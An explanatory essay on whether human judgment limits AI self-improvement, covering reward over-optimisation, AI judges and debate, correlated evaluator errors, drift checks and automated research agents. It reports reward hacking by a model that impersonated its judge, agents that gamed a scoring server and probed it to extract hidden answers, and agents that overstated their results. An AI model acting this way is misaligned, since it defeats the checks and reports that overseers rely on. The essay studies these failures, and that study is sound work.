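| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

In the third column, choosing from 22,000 answers is about as good as choosing from six. More human data moves the peak from 147 answers to about 1,400 and raises it by a quarter.

Gao and colleagues found that more data raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation, but they couldn't find a simple formula for how α and β depend on it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

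A formula came four years later from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

If K is smaller than ln M, the system could still get more out of the comparisons. If K is larger, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. K should therefore grow in step with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from up to about ten times as many answers.

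The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √ln M by only 12%. The formula fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when about a third of the labels were wrong, though for the smallest reward model plain ln M fitted almost equally well. A large reward model again supplied the labels in place of people. The theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing which answers are good. It therefore doesn't cover systems that keep collecting comparisons of their latest answers, like the one at Google DeepMind that matched standard training with a tenth of the comparisons.

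The timing of the comparisons may matter more than their number. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve:

quality = d(α − β ln d)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a system that travels a distance of 20 with one reward model peaks at a quality of 0.74 and ends back near zero. If people instead compare the system's newest answers after every 5 units, and the developer trains a new reward model each time, each stretch adds 0.70 and the system ends at 2.8. In general, k rounds of fresh comparisons over a total distance d add βd ln k to the final quality. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, assuming that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up. The four rounds in this example also require four times as many comparisons, if each round needs as many as the first.

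### Can written principles replace the comparisons?

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known method for training a model with written principles. People write the principles, such as a preference for the less harmful answer. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to them, and developers train it on the rewrites. An AI evaluator then compares pairs of new answers by the same principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices instead of on human judgments about harm.

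AI evaluators can agree closely with people. Huang and colleagues report that in the first stage of RSI Arena, scores on the AI-judged WildBench correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. This is strong evidence that an AI judge can rank models that differ a lot, but weaker evidence that it would stay reliable if models were trained to score well with it, because nobody had trained these models to do so.

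*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model, given written instructions to judge whether the final answer was correct, provided the rewards. This judge stayed fixed throughout training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

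Accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write comments as if it were the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Clear instructions hadn't prevented over-optimisation. Asking the judge to compare two solutions made the problem worse, because it often preferred one for reasons other than correctness.

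Training a critic alongside the model raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level. The critic earned rewards for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which may explain some of the delay in over-optimisation but wouldn't easily explain the higher peak. The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers required it to write between 50 and 150 words.

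Anthropic's automated code reviewer, which checks for bugs, security flaws and other defects, also applies standards that people set. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that running the reviewer on every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site, before they reached users. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would have been a substantial improvement. But the analysis covers only bugs that caused a known incident, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code. A Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting mistakes in code that Claude wrote, since it may tend to make the same ones.

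### Helping a person judge

An AI assistant can help a person reach a verdict without deciding for them. Suppose someone has to check the drug-trial summary with the wrong dose. The assistant can help in three common ways.

- Critique. An AI reads the summary and points out possible faults, for example that the dose looks too high. The person checks each complaint.
- Decomposition. An AI splits the summary into, say, 20 separate claims and finds the passage in the paper that bears on each. The person makes 20 easy judgments instead of a hard one.
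- Debate. One AI defends the summary and another attacks it. The person may only need to settle the point they end up disputing, such as whether the methods section gives 5 mg or 50. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Critique, decomposition and debate can each fail. AI critics sometimes report faults that don't exist. With decomposition, a person who checks a summary's 20 claims one by one, and judges each correctly 98% of the time, gets all 20 right only 67% of the time. They may also never notice that the summary left out a serious side effect. In a debate, the more skilled debater may win even when it is wrong.

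The most detailed experiment with human raters is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind. People and an AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual errors. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

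The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only one clearly raised accuracy. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, up from 71.3%. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy more when the AI was right but clearly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, a short form of debate, made no measurable difference.

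When people judged the difficult sentences with evidence to help them, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%. The comparison slightly overstates how much the assistant helped, because some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, when practised raters judged the difficult sentences without help, overall accuracy was 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and people became less accurate when they saw the AI's verdict and confidence along with all the other information.

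This division of labour saves a lot of time. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating the whole set takes about 10,500 ratings, or 420 hours at the pace of the first round. Rating only the difficult sentences takes about 1,540 ratings, or 104 hours at the slower pace of people working with evidence. But the AI was wrong about some 125 of the sentences it was confident about. Those account for about three quarters of the remaining errors, and no person would have looked at them.

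People can also improve on an AI's judgments when the AI is more accurate than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people reviewing default judgments, the court rulings that usually follow when a defendant doesn't respond. Without AI help, the reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement. When they had help, they sometimes followed bad advice but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they did better than the AI alone on most requirements.

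### Does debate work?

In early experiments, debate helped when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could, but often made little difference when everyone had the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

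The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve on the first critique. If that is also true for human judges, a single short critique would give most of the benefit with much less reading.

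*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 non-experts. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief. In the basic debate experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debate had three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, the false one half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

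The improvement is encouraging but smaller than it looks. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made them doubt themselves would also have raised their accuracy. And a judge who is right 57.6% of the time provides only about 0.017 bits of information about which statement is true. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and a group verdict that accurate provides about 0.07 bits. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate led to more accurate human judgments than one-sided advice did.

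When Carro and colleagues used AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. So a developer can't assume that a debate format that helps people will also help the AI evaluator that replaces them.

### Mistakes that evaluators share

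An evaluator can only catch a mistake it wouldn't make itself. If the system that writes drug-trial summaries and the model that checks them both misread dose increases, summaries with that error get high scores, and training makes the error more common.

Adding more evaluators helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items with known answers. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of r, then k judges are worth

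k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Using judges from different companies doesn't seem to stop them from making the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from one provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of judge made errors on largely the same cases. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer can give less weight to agreement between judges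 that tend to err together, but as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, a panel can't detect an error that every member endorses.

The same thing happens between a judge and the system it judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they were answers that they would have given themselves. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own provider. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which in a self-improvement loop would mean rejecting some real improvements.

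Errors could build up if each AI evaluator learns from the verdicts of the one before. Suppose the first evaluator misses 10% of the kinds of fault that matter, and each later one inherits its predecessor's blind spots and also misses 10% of the kinds its predecessor could recognise. The fifth evaluator would then miss 41% of the kinds of fault that matter, while the scores looked as good as ever. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. It would be worth measuring, because Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next.

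### Recalibrating with fresh human labels

The usual reply is that people can keep labelling a small random sample of outputs and use the labels to correct the evaluator. Like other random checks, this sample can reveal errors that every AI shares, unless people make them too.

Suppose 80% of a system's outputs are good, and the evaluator passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It then passes 82% of all outputs and agrees with people 90% of the time. If the system learns to write more convincing bad answers, the evaluator may start passing half of them. The pass rate rises from 82% to 86%, which looks like progress, but the share of good outputs is still 80%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to use a small labelled set to estimate how often a judge passes good and bad outputs, and then correct for both rates:

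share of good outputs = (pass rate − share of bad outputs passed) / (share of good passed − share of bad passed)

With the new rates, this gives (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 80%. The old rates give 86%, so the correction works only if the labels are recent.

*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement between a fixed evaluator and the people it should imitate. In the example, only the outputs had changed. But an evaluator can also change, for instance when its provider updates the model. To isolate that cause, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the evaluator rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at intervals. Since the items and labels stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the evaluator. The labels can be reused without more human work, but detecting drift caused by new kinds of output requires new labels.

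The number of new labels depends on how small a drift the team wants to notice. If p₀ is the usual rate of agreement with people and p₁ the rate after the drift, the formula for votes becomes

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

With the same allowances for error as before, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes (0.888/0.05)², or about 315 labels.

| Agreement falls from 90% to | Labels needed | Time at two minutes each |
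|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85 | 3 hours |
| 85% | 315 | 11 hours |
| 88% | 1,850 | 62 hours |
| 89% | 7,240 | 241 hours |

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a real system that used almost exactly the number in the second row. An AI judge checks short texts explaining why a service recommends something, and people label about 300 of these texts each week, following the same guidelines as the judge. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week, so nobody had to adjust it. But a sample of 300 could easily have missed a two-point fall. The reviewers also noticed kinds of failure that the guidelines didn't cover, which no agreement score would have shown.

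Teams can detect a drop in an evaluator's accuracy with fewer labels if they measure the specific outputs or topics where it got worse. In the example where the evaluator began passing half of the bad outputs, overall agreement falls from 90% to 86%, which takes about 480 labels to detect. Detecting the change in how often it passes bad outputs takes about 43 bad outputs, and a random sample of 217 should contain that many. Likewise, if agreement falls by ten points on a tenth of the topics, the overall rate drops by one point. Detecting that takes 7,240 random labels, or 85 from the affected topics if the team knows which they are.

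Careless labeling makes a drop in the evaluator's accuracy harder to detect. If people mislabel 10% of the sample at random, a five-point drop looks like a four-point drop, and detecting it takes about 760 labels instead of 315. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process for dealing with labeling errors. A person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the AI judge's verdict. If the two disagree, a second person reviews both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides on the final label. When agreement drops, the team investigates its human reviewers as well as the judge.

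Once a team has found drift, it can train the evaluator on the new labels or rewrite its instructions. *PromptOps* warns that rewriting instructions to fix known failures can break cases the evaluator used to handle well, so the team should also rerun the old labelled examples.

A corrected evaluator can also save only a limited amount of human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, combining its verdicts with human labels saves at most half the labels. If measuring a new model's accuracy would take 1,000 human labels, it still takes at least 500 with the judge's help. This limit often applies to the newest models, because no better judge exists yet.

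The labelling needed for a drift check depends on how often the system changes, not on how many outputs the evaluator scores. With 315 labels a week, people can monitor an evaluator whether it scores a thousand outputs or a million. But each new version of the system may exploit the evaluator in a new way. If a loop produced ten new versions a week and people ran a fresh check on each, the labelling would take about 105 hours, or the full working week of three people.

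## Which parts of self-improvement can do without human input?

A self-improvement loop can do without human input as long as an automatic check can distinguish better versions from worse ones. A timer can compare the speed of two versions of a training program, and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof, as often as needed. People still choose the problem, write the check and decide whether the result matters, but they do this once per project instead of once per version. Researchers disagree about whether this human work will hold back AI progress.

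### Why automatic checks escape the human limit

Suppose an agent makes a training program 1% faster, but the time of each run also varies randomly by about 1%. With the same allowances for error as for votes, confirming the gain takes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation / gain)²

runs of each version. Variation and gain are both 1%, so n is about 16, and 32 runs of two minutes each take a little over an hour. Ten such gains take about eleven hours on one machine, or one hour on ten machines. Confirming ten small gains in people's preferences took about 95,000 votes in the earlier example, and the only way to collect those faster is to find more voters.

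Unit tests work in a similar way. They run a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Existing software can supply many of these outputs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes training exercises in which an AI has to rebuild a real program, so the original shows what the copy should do. The original programmers' judgments still guide the training, but nobody has to make them again.

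A proof checker checks whether each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The result does not depend on how the agent found the proof or how many thousands of attempts failed first.

Agents can also write their own exercises. An agent might write a short program, run it, and have a copy of itself predict the output from the code. The prediction can be checked against the real output, so no person needs to grade it. The system keeps the exercises that the copy solves some of the time, because if the copy always succeeds or always fails, there are no better and worse attempts to learn from. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined the winner.

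Each of these checks leaves something for people to decide.

| Check | What the machine settles | What people still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether the program gives the listed outputs | Whether the list covers what users need |
| Proof checker | Whether every step follows from the last | Whether the formal statement says what the mathematicians meant |
| Timer | Which version is faster | What the program must not sacrifice for speed |
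| Self-written exercises | Whether the prediction matches the output | Whether the skill is useful for anything else |

Agents can fail even when there is a good way to check their work. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Developers can time and test this code too, so agents sometimes fail for reasons other than a shortage of human verdicts.

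People also still work alongside agents on problems where success can be measured with a timer. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot with a single task, and it doesn't show how well either model would have done alone.

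The improvements that agents find in this way may be the easier ones. Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) looks at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One of the deeper human contributions was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters, which cut the training time by 21%. In a separate task, an AI system wrote graphics-chip code that ran over 15% better than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better". This is valuable, but it's a different kind of contribution from a new training method. The comparison dates from the spring, and agents may have made deeper improvements since.

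### Nine agents and a score

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors is the best-known example of research that ran on an automatic check. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how well a strong model can learn a task when its only teacher is a weaker one. In the main task, a model with half a billion parameters labelled pairs of chat answers by which one was better, and got some of them wrong. A model with four billion parameters then learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

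PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, trained models and shared findings on a forum. They sent their predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned only a score. After 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

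The researchers and the agents didn't work under quite the same conditions. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents started from the researchers' code. The experiment still shows that agents can search for a better method cheaply, at about $22 an hour, when a server can score every attempt.

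Human input mattered most before the search began. The researchers chose the problem and the score, and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. More detailed guidance seemed to do harm. In preliminary runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work. Many of the correct answers also came from people, who had rated chat responses for earlier datasets.

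The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they exploited the fact that the most common answer was often right. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the weak teacher. They also tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. An agent extracted correct answers from the server by changing its prediction for a single question and resubmitting everything. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Repeating this could reveal one answer per submission.

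None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked some of them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours. So the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on other kinds of task. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one also worked on programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment, so its failure here doesn't directly test the method that reached 0.97. They suspect that they extracted the larger model's opinions too crudely, but they also say that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models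 they worked with.

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing coming up with ideas and testing them as the main bottleneck in this kind of research. They spent far less time checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, but they expect this to change if agents optimise only for results and the agents' ideas become harder to understand. People would then need to spend more time checking each result, even one with a perfect score.

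A follow-up project, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, applies the same approach to safety. Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and flattery. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring success in this field is enormously difficult. A model could do better on a deception benchmark while becoming more deceptive in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

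### When agents have to invent something

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on a measurable goal that called for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the agents tried to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method lets an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the agents' models had never seen it. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, the best result among these models, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

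The agents seem to have lacked a good enough idea. A shortage of human verdicts can't explain this result, because the agents could measure every attempt themselves. The test covers only one invention, and another might suit agents better or worse. The agents also overstated their achievements in their reports, which makes more work for people because they can't rely on an agent's own account of whether its research succeeded.

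Open-ended research often has no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers judge the attempts. These researchers had already spent months on the questions and could recognise real progress. The design was meant to avoid relying on benchmarks, which mostly contain narrow tasks with checkable answers, or on ordinary peer review, which is overloaded and inconsistent. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers rejected their attempts.

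The original authors did the grading, and people who have just answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. Two papers is also a very small sample. But the contrast with the weak-supervisor project is informative, because the agents ran experiments competently in both cases. The difference is that in one case a server showed them after every attempt whether they were getting closer, while in the other they had to work that out for themselves.

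### Do agents learn from extra feedback?

A fast and accurate check helps only if the agent can work out what to change. *RSIBench-Data* tested this with four agents on six benchmarks, for a total of 24 runs. In each run, an agent devised training data for the same base model, with a nominal limit of 16 hours and $500 for training. After each attempt, the agent received a score and records of what the model had done and where it had failed. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs.

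Luck alone could produce about that much progress. If an agent makes n attempts of the same average quality, the first will be the best about one time in n. Half of the runs had two to four valid attempts, and the others had five or more. So by luck alone, a later attempt should be the best in at least 15 of the 24 runs, if no attempts tie for first place. The comparison is rough, because agents could decide when to stop. Some runs do look like more than luck. Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 15% on a mathematics competition for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. Overall, though, the results give little reason to think that agents reliably turn feedback into better strategies.

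The benchmark also includes a small experiment that is closer to recursive self-improvement. An agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to make the same model better at programming, but none of its versions beat the unmodified model, which solved 33% of the tasks. The agent's first complete attempt scored 8%, because its training data was missing the results of the commands that the model was supposed to learn from. After the agent repaired the data and changed its approach, the score rose to 21%. The best version scored 22%. It came from a test of whether training itself was doing the damage, in which the agent changed the model as little as possible, using one short example and a single training step.

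*RSIBench-Data* ran each combination of agent and benchmark only once, and it used the same tasks to choose the best version and to score it. Repeated runs on new tasks would show whether any agent is consistently better at learning from its failures.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects human judgment to remain a limit. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors, but predicts that friction from three main sources will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

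1. Agents are good at improving one number at a time. Building a leading model means balancing many qualities at once, some of which nobody can measure well. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last few percent of performance, especially in achieving it without damaging something else.
2. Extra agents add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and they all compete for the attention of the same few people. A researcher can find useful work for three or four agents, and some can for thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day.
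3. Companies have limited computing power and money. People will go on arguing about which projects deserve them, however good the models become.

The weak-supervisor experiment supports the second point, since agents without assigned directions converged on the same few ideas. It also suggests that the problem is partly solvable, because nine short directions were enough to keep nine agents from converging, though nobody knows whether this would work with thousands of agents.

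Anthropic disagrees about how much the remaining human work matters, arguing that breakthroughs are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people could spend most of their time on that small part of the work while agents do the rest, so each person would direct far more research. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years.

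Both positions can fit the same facts. Lambert's explanation depends on human judgment being hard to replace, and Anthropic's depends on a small amount of that judgment having a large effect. Economists have a standard way to describe this difference.

### Can AI work replace human judgment?

Suppose research needs two inputs, human judgment (H) and AI work (M), and both start at 1. A common formula for combining them is

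output = (½H^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows what happens when AI work grows and human judgment stays fixed.

| Can AI work replace human judgment? | σ | Output with 100 times the AI work | Output with 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | Unlimited | 50.5 | 5,000 |
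| Easily | 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| To some extent | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, output can never more than double, as in Amdahl's law for a project in which humans did half the work. In the second row, human judgment helps but never limits output. The agents are equally productive in both rows, so a company can't tell which row it is in by measuring how much work they do.

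Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't pick a value for σ, because they think too little is known about how people and AI systems combine in research. They look at the whole loop instead. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself, without any growth in human labour or computing power, if

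return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They put the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The product exceeds 1 if the middle term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to raise research productivity by that much.

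The middle term is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speedup. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to ln(4)/16, or about 9%, per point. The product is then about 0.56, so each gain in algorithms leads to another gain 56% as large, then one 32% as large, and the effect fades. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate but think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

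As AI work becomes abundant, the middle term depends on how easily AI work substitutes for human work, which σ measures. With σ = 0.5 and 100 times the original AI work, 10% more AI work raises output by less than 0.1%, and the loop stalls. With σ = 2, the same addition raises output by 9%. Computing power for experiments can be a bottleneck in the same way, and existing estimates of how well labour substitutes for it are inconclusive.

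Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, which automatic checks can usually measure. AI systems could therefore improve quickly at designing faster training methods but slowly at things that only people can judge. This would widen the human-input gap without slowing the loop.

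A narrow acceleration could also end quickly. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, automated research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. After that, progress depends on the parts that agents are worse at improving.

### What happens when human data runs out?

Forethought, a research group, argues that a shortage of human data would slow a "software intelligence explosion" but not stop it. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster inside existing data centres.

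The first is that human data can only be so good. Developers now improve their training data by filtering human writing, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from human software. Once AI systems do better work than any person, people can no longer give them better examples to learn from. The systems would have to produce those examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result.

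Forethought calls the second obstacle a paradigm tax. Today's models work well with current AI methods because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote about them. If an AI system invents a new method, there will be no such material about it, and a single write-up won't be enough while models still need far more examples than people do. An AI system that switches to new methods could therefore become worse at research.

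Forethought mainly argues that these obstacles make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose successive generations of AI would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months to develop. If missing human data makes each step take 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months instead, so progress would be slower but still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the missing data made the whole process take more than twice as long.

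The conclusion depends heavily on the handicap staying the same. If the handicap grew by a third with each generation, from 1.5 times to 2 and then 2.7, every step would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Human review could plausibly become harder in this way, as each generation's work gets further beyond what reviewers understand. Forethought's argument also works better for skills than for preferences, because AI systems can't learn preferences from exercises they write themselves.

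Forethought concedes that missing data could significantly delay the stage before the acceleration, in which AI first becomes as good as people at AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but far fewer examples of good research judgment. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration altogether. Its disagreement with Lambert is therefore narrower than it seems, because Lambert mostly describes problems that arise before AI can replace the best researchers.

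### How fast is progress at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most direct evidence about the present. METR had access to internal data and staff from mid-August to late October. On an index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration was also about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is taken literally, the pace would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI.

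This is evidence against a strong version of Lambert's view, in which friction already keeps progress linear. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next year. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because it mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify. A shortage of human judgment should also matter least on those tasks. If Anthropic's models had stopped improving in ways that only careful human review can detect, the index might look much the same. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

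Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

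In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. If research productivity did double between the two models, the gain would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold unless the newer model scored at least 4.5 points higher. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since experiments still need computing time. The polls mainly show why an average over the past two years could miss a recent change.

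thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That goes well beyond what METR measured. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and by McCandlish's account METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

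### The case for improving together

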